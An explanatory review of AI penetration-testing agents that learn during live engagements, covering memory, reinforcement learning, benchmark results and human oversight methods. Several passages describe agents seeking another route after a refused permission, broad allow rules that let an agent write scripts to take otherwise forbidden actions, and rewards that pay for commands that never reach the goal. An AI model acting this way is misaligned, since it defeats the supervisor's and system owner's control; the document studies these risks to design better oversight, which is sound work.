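# Security Agents That Learn During Live Testing: Human Supervision, Case Selection and Drift

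## What does it mean for a security agent to learn during a live test?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Human specialists did this work for years, and since 2023 researchers have also built AI agents for it. In these agents, a large language model picks a command, runs it against the target and reads the output. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted two papers in the area from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

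Some security agents keep notes about what worked, scripts they wrote, or sometimes changes to the model itself, so each job starts with a slightly different agent. In a laboratory, this mostly affects performance, but on a system in real use it also raises the question of whether the agent is still authorized, because the owner agreed to let in a particular agent and a somewhat different one may be doing the work by the tenth day.

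### Penetration tests and their scope

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting phases. During planning, the parties agree on rules and goals. During discovery, the testers find out which machines respond and which services and versions they run, then compare the results with databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit what they have found. A successful attack confirms a weakness, whereas a vulnerability scanner reports only that one may exist. New access often exposes more of the network, so the testers return to discovery. Most tests look for several weaknesses that together give more access than any one would alone. Reporting runs alongside the other phases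 and ends with a document that lists the vulnerabilities, rates their risk and recommends fixes.

The scope of a test is the set of systems, methods and times that the owner has authorised. Practitioners often separate what the testers may test from how they may test it. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), calls the first "scope" and the second "rules of engagement". NIST (2008) describes rules of engagement as detailed constraints that the parties settle before the test begins. Scope as defined here includes both. For instance, an owner may forbid a certain tool or permit it only at night.

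A live test is a penetration test on systems in real use. *How to do penetration tests*, guidance from a British ministry, instead advises service teams to test a separate copy that behaves like the live service. But copies usually differ from the original somewhere, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that testers can miss vulnerabilities as a result.

Tests also need repeating. In 2008 Scarfone and colleagues thought one a year might be enough, given the cost and danger. The British government, in its guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, asks teams to test frequently while they build. Memory would clearly be useful to an agent that tests the same systems repeatedly.

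### What the agent does

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's basic cycle. The agent observes the current state, such as the output of a scan, then chooses an action, such as running another tool, and carries it out. It reasons about the result before choosing again, often over many rounds. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, whether someone wrote that rule or the agent learned it.

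According to He and colleagues, early systems such as PentestGPT did only the reasoning, and a human had to type the commands and paste back the results. Later agents run the commands themselves. They can move from reconnaissance to exploitation and then to privilege escalation (turning ordinary access into an administrator's) without returning control to a person, although He and colleagues still consider long multi-stage attacks an open problem.

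In an invented example, a booking company lets a testing firm run an agent against its live website for ten days. The scope covers the public site and a few customer accounts that the company created for the test. It excludes the payment provider and any action that would cancel a real reservation. The agent types a marker word into the destination field of the search page, looks at how the page returns the word, infers which characters the site filters out, and chooses its next input accordingly. Most of its choices are routine, but about 200 a day are doubtful, such as whether an odd error message indicates a real weakness or whether a request would change a stranger's booking. The firm has one expert, who can judge 20 of these decisions a day. Over the ten days, the expert judges 200 of the 2,000 doubtful decisions, and the agent settles the other 1,800 by its own policy.

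### When adaptation becomes learning

An agent adapts when it tries a new input after a site blocks its first one. Usually that adaptation is held only in the model's context, the text it works from during a task, and is lost when the task ends, so the agent starts the next task with the same policy as before. Persistent learning is a change that outlasts the task, in the agent's weights (the numbers inside the model), memory, tools or workflow.

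*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a self-evolving agent. Its changes must come from experience, they must have a lasting effect on its policy, and the agent must be able to explore or learn on its own initiative. The third condition is stricter than security work needs. An agent that changes only when an expert corrects it would probably count as a "passive" learner in the survey's terms, but the correction still alters what the agent does on a live system.

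Slightly adapted from their version, the update has this general form:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

- θ is the agent before the update: its model, memory, tools and workflow.
- τ, the trajectory, is the record of what the agent observed and did.
- r is the feedback, a score or a piece of text, which may come from the target, from a program that evaluates the work or from a person.
- f is the procedure that turns these into a change, and θ′ is the agent afterwards.

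Gao and colleagues write Π for the whole agent and keep θ for the model and its context, but the idea is the same.

The formula doesn't require retraining. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026), an analysis of language-model testing agents, describes one whose f is simple record-keeping. After a task, an evaluator component writes a report on the result, with a quality score and suggestions for improvement, and a small database stores it. Before the next task, the agent searches its memory using the new task description and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. The weights stay the same, but the policy can still change because the model is now choosing with a different prompt.

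Suppose the agent sends a burst of searches to the booking site and the site slows down for customers. The log of those requests is τ. The expert replies that the agent must keep to two requests a second on the search page, and that correction is r. A lesson is a piece of text that the agent keeps in memory and consults later. A good f would add the lesson "no more than two requests a second on the search page". A poor f might generalise too far from the same log and correction and add "leave the search page alone", so the agent would skip an important part of the site for the remaining days. An expert who reads only the log of actions may not notice the mistake until the tests of the search page fail to appear.

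### Three timescales

Learning can take effect during a task, between tasks in one engagement (the whole job for one owner, ten days in the example), or between releases of the product. Gao and colleagues use only two categories, learning during tasks ("intra-test-time") and learning between them ("inter-test-time"). "Test-time" is the machine-learning term for the period when a model is in use and does not refer to penetration tests.

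Most changes to an agent during a task are temporary, but some persist, so the timing of a change doesn't determine how long it lasts. Gao and colleagues describe one method that adjusts a model's weights for a single hard case and then resets them, and another that keeps its weight changes.

An agent carries what it learns from one task to the next mostly through memory. *AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) describes a web-testing agent with a short-term and a long-term store. The short-term store holds the inputs the agent has already tried in the current engagement, their outcomes and the filters it has inferred, so that it doesn't repeat itself. The long-term store keeps ways round filters, and past success rates, for use on other targets. On the booking site, what the agent learned about the search page on Monday could similarly shorten its work on the reviews page on Tuesday.

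Between releases, the vendor retrains or replaces the model, edits the workflow, and ships the result to its customers. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, was at version 0.1.0 in April 2026. It includes requirements for tracking changes in the model, retesting safety controls after platform updates and notifying customers of updates that affect behaviour. But an agent that learns during a test writes lessons without a new release. If nobody clears a long-term store like AWE's, it can carry a change from one customer's test into the next while the version number stays the same.

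The timescale also determines how much time a person has to review an update. An update during a task may take effect within seconds. An expert might have an evening to review one between tasks, and a vendor can run a full set of regression tests before a release.

### Why a live test is a hard place to learn

Much of the research on testing agents was done in practice environments. He et al. labelled 81 papers by the environment in which the agents ran. All 19 benchmarks and the great majority of the general-purpose systems used simulated laboratories or capture-the-flag platforms. The ARTEMIS study, which used a live university network, is one of the exceptions. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the attacker proves success by retrieving a hidden string called the flag. The XBOW benchmark, on which Jaswal and Baghel evaluated AWE, consists of 104 vulnerable web applications, each in its own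 container, and only a complete attack reaches the flag. This setup is close to ideal for a learning agent because the feedback is immediate and hard to misread, and someone can start a fresh container after a disastrous attempt.

The booking site has no fresh container. Scarfone and colleagues say that a test may damage systems or stop them working, and that experienced testers can lower this risk but never remove it. OWASP requires a human decision before any irreversible action. An agent that learns by trial and error therefore can't make some of the errors that would teach it most, and must get that knowledge from people or from simulation. What it learns in simulation carries over imperfectly. According to *APT-Agent* (2026), testing agents that use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, depend heavily on the fidelity of the simulation and struggle in realistic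 environments.

Feedback on findings can come late or never. Some findings are easy to confirm. For example, AWE runs a suspected script injection in a controlled browser and checks whether the script executes. But if the agent suspects that a malformed request would crash the reservation database, the conclusive check is to send the request, which the owner would forbid. Someone then has to reason from indirect signs or ask the company's engineers. A failed attack is also weak evidence that there is no flaw, since another variant might have worked. The agent keeps working in the meantime, so if the verdict on a Monday finding arrives on Thursday, it will have faced about 600 more doubtful decisions by then, and may have made some of them using a lesson it drew from a false finding.

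The target also changes during a test. Scarfone and colleagues describe an assessment as a snapshot of security at a given moment. If the booking company's developers release new code on day four, what the agent learned on day two about which characters the search field filters may no longer be true. Environment drift is this kind of change in the tested systems or in the threats against them. The agent can cause some of the change itself, because an exploit may alter the state of the network's security. From then on, the agent is partly observing its own effects.

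An agent also learns by exploring, which means trying actions whose outcome it cannot yet predict. Surprising outcomes give it information, but on the live site, unlike on a copy, these actions can also cause an outage for people trying to book a room. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to move any technique that is likely to cause a denial of service to a non-production system. The stakes are higher where computers run machinery. Turner, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that testers without the right expertise could unintentionally affect operational systems, with real-world consequences. Repeating what has worked before is more cautious, but an agent that does only this will learn little.

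### The people who supply the feedback

Three human roles matter in a live test. The operator is the expert who supervises the agent and can stop or redirect it. The validator decides whether a reported finding is real and how serious it is. The system owner authorises the test, sets its scope and bears the consequences. Schemes for human testers already separate some of these roles. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* distinguishes the customer, who contracts for the test, from a team leader, who is accountable for it and stays reachable throughout. For autonomous platforms, OWASP's *APTS* standard has separate groups of requirements for human oversight and for reporting, which includes validating findings.

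Each role supplies a different r. The operator can comment on an action within minutes. The validator judges the finding, usually later. The owner may discover only after the test that an action harmed the business. These signals can conflict. Suppose the agent strays outside the scope and finds a weakness there, and the validator confirms it. An agent that learns only from the validator will then have a reason to stray again.

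Supervising a learning agent involves deciding whether it may take a particular step (action approval) and whether it may keep something it has learned (update approval). Updates need their own check because they can introduce vulnerabilities or harmful behaviour, as Gao and colleagues warn of tools that agents write for themselves. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

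At the booking company, one person is both the operator and the validator, and she can make 20 judgements a day. Each lesson she checks uses one of them, leaving one fewer for actions and findings. An unchecked lesson can affect any of the 1,800 decisions she never sees.

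## How does the agent learn from experience, and how much does it gain?

An agent can learn by changing its weights or the text and code around them. It can save a note in a moment, but changing the weights requires a training run on specialised hardware. Researchers have tested both methods in practice environments, and the results range from no improvement to eight times as many solved tasks.

### Learning what an action is worth

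In *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing*, Curtis and Eisty (2025) reviewed 58 peer-reviewed studies and found that 77% focused on reinforcement learning. According to *APT-Agent*, reinforcement learning systems usually treat a test as a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action.

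Q-learning is a standard method for such problems. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action. This is its estimate of the total reward it will eventually collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

- r is the reward for this step, and s′ is the new state.
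- max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's estimate for the best action available in the new state.
- γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.
- α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose an agent practises on a copy of the booking site. It has found the search page but doesn't yet know what the page filters out, and it values the action "send a marker word" at 0.20. Sending the word brings no reward but reveals the filter, and in this new state the agent values its best action at 0.80. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the updated value would be 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 if the agent relied only on this experience. That is 0.52 above the old estimate, and the agent raises its estimate by half the difference, to 0.46. If the agent repeats this often enough, the reward for a confirmed weakness also raises the values of the early steps that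 made it possible.

A real website has too many states for a table of such numbers, so researchers replace the table with a neural network that estimates the values. Some also build in expert knowledge. *APT-Agent*, for example, cites a system that learns more efficiently because its descriptions of states and actions include such knowledge. These methods usually limit the agent to a fixed list of actions, but a language model can write any command, so developers of newer agents mostly train it in a different way.

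### Training a language model by comparing its attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same task. *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse reports about cyber threats, sets out the procedure. The model produces a group of answers to one prompt, and a program scores each answer. The training procedure then works out how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group. In the usual form, this "advantage" is

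Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes the words in above-average attempts more likely and the words in below-average attempts less likely. Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt should go, and GRPO saves that cost by using the group average.

A limit on each update keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. Let ρ be the probability of the agent's output under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The procedure maximises the average of

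min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

in which "clip" holds ρ within the given range. If ε is 0.2 and an attempt had a positive advantage, the model gets no further credit once it has made that output 20% more likely.

An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, since every advantage is then zero. A weak penetration testing agent fails most tasks on every attempt, so its developers must either choose easier tasks or reward partial progress.

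### The case of Pentest-R1

*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a small open model with eight billion parameters, first offline on records of expert work and then online in a practice environment.

For the offline stage, the researchers collected more than 500 public walkthroughs, in which experts explain how they broke into deliberately vulnerable machines, and extracted each command and its output. Walkthroughs rarely record everything the expert was thinking, so a second language model wrote a plausible thought to precede each command. People proofread the results, which contained about 14,000 steps. At each step, the agent saw the history so far and proposed the next thought and command, without the command being run. It earned up to 1.0 for matching the expert's command, 0.2 for the right step number and 0.6 for correct formatting. Formatting therefore accounted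 for a third of the available reward, regardless of whether the agent chose a good command or kept its place in the attack. The scheme also gave little or no credit for a different but equally effective command.

In the online stage, the agent ran its commands in InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. It made four attempts at each task, of up to eight turns each, and the program reset the environment before every attempt. The agent gained 0.1 for a valid command that ran successfully, lost 0.1 for a failed one, and gained 1.0 for capturing the flag.

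Here is an invented group of four attempts under that scheme:

- Three successful commands and then the flag: 1.3
- Three successful commands, no flag: 0.3
- Two successful commands and one failure: 0.1
- One successful command and two failures: −0.1

The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.54, which gives advantages of roughly 1.67, −0.19, −0.56 and −0.93. The update would strongly reinforce the attempt that found the flag and slightly discourage the second attempt, even though all its commands worked. All commands in an attempt share one advantage, so a pointless command in the successful attempt gets the same credit as the decisive one.

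Kong and colleagues then tested the agent on two other benchmarks, AutoPenBench and Cybench. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts captured the flag. The task counts here are calculated from their percentages.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (3.0%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Ordinary imitation of the walkthroughs | 1 (3.0%) | 3 (7.5%) |
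| Offline reinforcement learning only | 3 (9.1%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Online reinforcement learning only | 3 (9.1%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Both stages | 8 (24.2%) | 6 (15.0%) |

On AutoPenBench, the two stages together did much better than either alone. The gain seems to come mostly from finishing attacks, since the untrained model already completed 29.7% of the intermediate steps and the full system completed 33.4%. On Cybench, the full system solved only one more task than the version with offline training alone. Kong and colleagues give one score per version and no margin of error, so that difference could easily be luck.

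The trained agent solved one more AutoPenBench task than GPT-4o and one fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these comparisons with other companies' models are out of date because newer models have replaced both. The comparison within the table remains more useful because every row starts from the same model.

Imitation alone produced no gain in this experiment. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains agents to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, offers an explanation. A model that only copies a teacher may pick up the teacher's style without the ability. The teacher's records also don't show how to recover from mistakes the teacher never made, whereas practising online exposes the agent to its own mistakes.

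### What the reward pays for

The reward in Pentest-R1 can score an attempt that misses the flag above one that captures it. With the published values, an attempt with eight successful commands and no flag earns 0.8, while an attempt that fails seven times and then captures the flag earns 0.3. If both are in the same group, GRPO will favour the one without the flag. Rewarding partial progress helps a weak agent get started, but here it can also teach the agent to run commands that succeed without helping it find the flag. On a live site, those commands would add traffic for no benefit.

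*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* avoids this problem by making verified administrator access the main reward. Efficiency can add at most 0.1, and only when the attack succeeds. Breaking the rules for calling tools lowers the reward by at most 0.05. Every successful attack therefore scores higher than every failed one, and short successes score higher than wasteful ones.

The program that checks for success can be wrong too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of known software bugs, where the agent has to produce an input that triggers each particular bug. Getting a crash is fairly easy because large programs often have dozens of ways to crash, so the checker has to tell the intended crash from the rest. One common check accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired version.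 If the repair was incomplete, this check rejects correct answers. If the developers changed something unrelated between the two versions, that change alone can flip the verdict. Training on many such wrong verdicts pushes the model in the wrong direction.

### Learning without changing the weights

The booking company's testing firm probably wouldn't train a model during a ten-day job, but it could let the agent save lessons. The difficult part is deciding which lessons to reuse. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) describes EvoRepair, an agent that fixes vulnerabilities rather than carrying out penetration tests. EvoRepair compares the quality of its experiences over successive repair attempts. When it later searches its memory, it considers both an experience's quality and its relevance to the new problem.

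Relevance alone wouldn't be enough to choose between lessons on the booking site. "No more than two requests a second on the search page" and "leave the search page alone" are equally relevant when the agent returns to that page. A quality score could separate them if it came from a reliable source. A repair agent can often check its fix by running the program's tests, but a testing agent that skips the search page gets no error showing what it missed, so a person may have to correct the lesson.

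Some agents consult stored text that they never add to. *Hackers or Hallucinators* describes CyberStrike, a testing agent with a library of documents on 22 skills. The agent can list the documents and open one when it needs it. The documents help during a task, but using them isn't learning from experience, since nothing that happens in a test changes the library.

An agent can also write its own tools. *Learning from Repair Experience* mentions Live-SWE-Agent, a software-repair agent that develops its tools while it works. In a penetration test, an agent that keeps typing the same sequence of commands might save them as a script with a short description. Later it runs the script instead of working out the steps again. A good script is more dependable than a written lesson because it does the same thing every time, while the model has to interpret a lesson each time it reads one. However,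 a script with the wrong request rate will repeat that mistake on every run.

These methods can also contribute to training. *Learning from Repair Experience* describes another system, EvolveR, which condenses past interactions into reusable principles and then uses reinforcement learning to improve the agent further.

### Specialist agents built during the test

In *PenForge* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds other agents while it tests a web application. A planner explores the site, looks up background knowledge on security and ranks the kinds of attack most likely to work. A language model then writes instructions for an agent that specializes in the top-ranked attack. The instructions include what the planner has learned about the site, some good practices and limits on what the specialist may do. The specialist gets up to 30 steps. If it fails, the planner reads a log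 of its actions, reconsiders the ranking and builds a specialist for the next attack.

Huang and colleagues tested this on CVE-Bench, a collection of 40 serious vulnerabilities in real web applications. PenForge received the site's address and a list of eight possible kinds of attack, and had to find the weakness itself. With five attempts per target, it exploited 12 of the 40. The best earlier system, which uses specialists that people prepared in advance, exploited 4. The estimated success rates on a single attempt were 20.5% for PenForge and 8.0% for the earlier system.

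Some of PenForge's threefold improvement could come from its model or its early exploration of the site rather than from building specialists. Huang and colleagues took the earlier systems' scores from the CVE-Bench paper and did not rerun those agents with PenForge's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also didn't test PenForge without the specialist-building step. Most failures occurred because a specialist picked the wrong tool or used the right one with the wrong settings.

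Each PenForge specialist agent lasts for one attempt, so the system shows no persistent learning unless someone keeps the specialists or the log for a later job. If the testing firm kept the specialists, it would accumulate agents that no one had approved individually.

### How far a small budget goes

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of improving one agent on a fixed budget. Safety evaluations usually test an agent as its developer supplies it, but an attacker can improve it first, so they tested how much improvement an attacker could achieve with little money. The budget was eight hours on an H100 AI processor, for less than $36 in total. They allowed no help from people or stronger models.

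The agent used an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues divided 90 InterCode CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for the final test. Before any improvement, the agent solved an average of 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. With the budget, the best result was more than 40% higher. If this is a relative gain, the agent went from solving about 21 test tasks to about 29.

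Refining the prompt produced the largest gain. After a failed attempt, the model read the record of that attempt and rewrote its own starting instructions for the task before trying again. This takes only one extra model call per attempt, and it worked better than retrying with the same instructions. Retrying without changes also helped considerably, as did allowing more turns per attempt, but both had diminishing returns. Agents with more turns often got stuck repeating the same command.

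Wei and colleagues used self-training to update the model's weights, training it on 33 successful attempts at the development tasks. Five passes through this small set improved results on the test tasks, whatever the number of attempts. After ten passes, the model did better on first attempts at the development tasks, but its attempts had become too similar, so it did worse than before that extra training when it could try a task many times. In another method, the model redesigned the agent's workflow and kept the versions that scored best. This also raised first-attempt success, although scores fluctuated from one version to the next.

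Part of the headline gain doesn't reflect lasting learning. The 0.58 success rate is for one attempt, while the improved agent could make several, and a task counted as solved if any of them worked. An agent with a 30% chance on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵), without learning anything. The refined prompts carried information from one attempt to the next, but they applied to a single task. Only self-training and the new workflows left the agent better prepared for a different task.

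Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a file on the attacker's own computer, from targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts. A login page, for example, may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and the attacker can't undo that. They put penetration tests in the second group and allow only one attempt at such targets. This rules out repetition and prompt refinement, which gave much of the improvement for the least money. Training the model or redesigning the workflow beforehand is still possible but takes more computing.

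### Does a better memory help?

Memory is the most obvious way for an agent to benefit from experience, and several developers have blamed poor memory for the failures of testing agents. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in two versions of PentestGPT. In the older version, a person typed the commands for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The newer version ran by itself with Claude Opus 4.8.

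Lovelace and colleagues gave each version a written record of the parts of the target it had already explored. In the newer version, ordinary code copied each observation into the record, and the planning model could read it before choosing another exploration task. In the older version, the model wrote the entries itself, which took an extra call on every cycle. Both records started empty and lasted for one trial. The experiment therefore tested memory within a task and provides little evidence about a long-term store that carries lessons from one customer to another.

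Neither version solved more machines with the record than without it. The newer version had no room to improve, because it had already solved all three practice machines in every trial without it. On the machine Bob, it averaged 9.3 planning decisions without the record and 9.0 with it, at almost the same cost. On another, Tr0ll, the average fell from 9.0 decisions to 6.3. Lovelace and colleagues don't credit the record for this, because the agent hadn't been repeating its exploration in either condition. There were also only three trials in each condition, and the cost of the Bob trials without the record ranged from $1.84 to $10.28.

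On the one machine where Lovelace and colleagues tested the older version's notes, the agent took 2.4 cycles on average with or without them, but the notes raised its reasoning time per cycle from 99 seconds to 287. Memory added less overhead in the newer version. In one early trial, however, the model that carries out tasks could also read the record, and it spent so many of its limited turns looking things up that it stopped one step short of full control of the machine. Lovelace and colleagues then restricted the record to the planning model.

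They suspect that planning is the bottleneck. They reviewed three trials in which the older version stalled, and in all three the agent kept varying an approach that wasn't working. In one, it had found a file whose name was the password, but it tried the file's contents instead and then spent about ten cycles guessing passwords.

Further trials on a longer target, with Claude Opus 5 and no added memory, supported the same conclusion. In each of three runs, the agent worked through 56 to 59 tasks, almost all of them exploration or testing. It made no exploitation attempts in two runs and four failed attempts in the third. It never repeated a task with the same objective, but it kept dividing the same two parts of the target into smaller questions.

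This is suggestive, but the sample is very small. In one of the older version's stalled trials, the agent did spend a long period repeating analysis it had apparently forgotten, so memory played some part. The newer version never lost track of its findings on the short machines, so those trials couldn't show whether the record helps an agent that does lose track. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the longer target again with the memory switched on.

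A larger review gives more weight to memory, or at least to whether what agents remember is still true. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies. They found that agents handle individual stages of an attack fairly well, but often lose track of passwords, sessions and network routes from one stage to the next. In one benchmark in the review, the success rate over the whole process was 31%. Agents used out-of-date information or attached it to the wrong machine, and took plausible output as proof that an action had worked.

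The two accounts are compatible. An agent can store every observation and still fail because the network has changed since it made them. A record of explored pages, for example, won't help if a password has expired. The reviewers also cite Incalmo, which reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory networks, while the best alternative did so in 3, so these agents can in principle carry out long attacks.

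### From the laboratory to a live test

No published trial appears to have updated an agent's weights on a production system under expert supervision. A company may have tried it privately.

GRPO would be awkward to use on a live site. Pentest-R1 resets its environment before each of the four attempts, so differences in reward come mostly from the agent's own choices. On the booking site, the second attempt would start in whatever state the first one left. If the first attempt locked a test account and the second failed because of it, the update would wrongly discourage the commands in the second. Each update would also require many actions, since four attempts of eight turns make up to 32 commands on one task. If all 32 were doubtful enough to need the expert, they would use up more than a day and a half of her judgements.

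Q-learning can update after a single step and doesn't need a reset. But it usually needs many trials of an action before its estimate of that action's value settles, and on a live site each trial could affect a customer. Neither method provides a reward, so an automatic check or the expert would have to supply one.

It would be safer for the agent to learn from the live test by training on a copy of the site. Wei and colleagues describe how an attacker could study a target, train on practice tasks that behave like it and then attack the real system once. An authorised testing firm could do something similar with its own logs. It could train the agent on the copy overnight, compare the old and new versions there and let the expert choose between them in the morning. The gain would depend on how closely the copy resembled the site. The evidence that such training carries over to new targets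 is encouraging but limited. Pentest-R1 improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, while Wei and colleagues' self-trained agent faced new tasks from the same student competition. Neither agent worked on a site that had customers or that changed during the test.

In the laboratory, training, better prompts and repeated attempts can increase the number of attacks an agent completes when feedback is reliable and failure has few consequences, but the results don't show how much damage the agent would do while learning. Kong, Wei, Huang, Lovelace and their colleagues scored their agents mainly on completed attacks, and none of them reports how many outages or actions outside an authorised scope occurred. According to Markovic, the California State reviewers want future evaluations to track locked accounts and disrupted services, and to measure whether the agent restored the files and settings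 it changed.

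## How can an expert oversee what the agent does while it is testing?

A human expert can step in before a testing agent acts, while it works or after it reports a finding. The table compares five ways to do this on the booking site, assuming each judgement takes the expert three minutes. All five apply to the agent's actions rather than its updates.

| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | What it misses | Time it takes |
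|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each step | Any harmful action the expert recognises from the request | Harm the request doesn't reveal | Ten hours a day for the doubtful decisions alone |
| Approval by risk class | Actions in a forbidden class, or in a class that needs permission | Actions that end up in the wrong class | An hour for every 20 requests, plus writing the rules |
| Monitoring with a stop button | Further damage once something looks wrong | Damage from a single fast action | As long as the agent runs |
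| Takeover | Repeated mistakes and dead ends | Whatever happened before the expert stepped in | Minutes to hours each time |
| Checking findings afterwards | False findings in the owner's report | Harm during the test, and weaknesses the agent never found | Often more than three minutes per finding |

### Approving every step

The agent faces about 200 doubtful decisions a day on the booking site. The expert needs three minutes to review each one, so reviewing them all would take ten hours. She has one hour a day, which is enough for 20. Even if she spent an entire eight-hour day on them, she would reach only 160, and the agent would have to stop and wait for each answer. If she had to approve every step, she would also have to review the routine actions.

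In return, she can stop a harmful action before it happens, which matters most when nobody can reverse the result. But the request has to show her what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, and weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information to decide sensibly (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. On the booking site, a request that shows only a web address and a string of parameters is similarly hard to judge, because the expert needs to know that the action might change a stranger's booking.

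Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, reports that developers design agents to look for another route after a refusal. If the expert refuses to let the agent edit a reservation through the website, it may try the same edit through the mobile app. To prevent this, she would have to forbid the edit by any route.

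### Approving by class of risk

The expert can save time by writing rules in advance. She might allow the agent to read public pages, make it ask before it changes any booking, and forbid all contact with the payment provider. Ordinary software can enforce some of these rules without anyone's judgement. A firewall, for example, could block all traffic from the agent to the payment provider. Lovelace and colleagues describe a controller in the newer version of PentestGPT that works without a language model. The models propose tasks, and the controller checks whether each task is within scope and whether the evidence for each result is an exact excerpt from real output. Rules about consequences are harder to enforce, because almost the same request may create a harmless test booking or cancel a real one.

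In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people use such rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Some participants chose whether to approve each action. Others judged only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on to them. The rest wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

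Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 53.9% with the automated reviewer and 39.6% with personal rules. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than judging every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11. However, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so the study doesn't show why people with rules approved more. An expert with a written scope would probably choose "never" more often than someone planning a trip.

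Rules also depend on putting each action in the right class. Yan had a language model sort software tools into categories and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The model's sorting errors let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and Yan concludes that the sorter isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

People sometimes write rules that allow far more than they seem to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of the coding agent's active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without permission. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do nearly anything a shell command can. A testing agent with such a rule could write a Python script to take an action that its other rules forbid.

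### Watching with a stop button

The expert can also let the agent work and stop it if something goes wrong. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) supervised agents this way on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They compared ten professionals, several existing agents and their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model launches sub-agents to investigate different targets.

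A member of the research team watched every agent session from start to finish and could stop the agent by killing its process, shutting down the machine it ran on or cutting its network connection. These observers were computer science students with some security experience, and the university's IT department trained them before the study. Someone from the IT department also watched the network's logs for problems that the agent's own record might not show. The researchers defined in advance what counted as out of scope or unsafe, including locked accounts and service outages.

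The researchers saw no agent leave the scope or do anything unsafe, so those runs don't show whether a watcher would have reacted in time. ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents working at once, and nearly three on average, which is a lot for one person to follow. An agent can send a damaging command faster than a person can read it, so a stop button mainly keeps the damage from continuing. If the agent sends the booking site a burst of searches, the site will be slow for customers until the watcher notices and stops the agent.

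Stopping an agent partway through a test can also leave the target worse off than letting it finish. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a laboratory version of a company's Windows network. One of the attack sequences starts by turning off a machine's antivirus and monitoring, and ends by turning the monitoring back on. If an operator stopped a similar live test halfway through, the machine would stay unprotected until someone repaired it. The operator therefore needs a list of what the agent has changed as well as a way to stop it.

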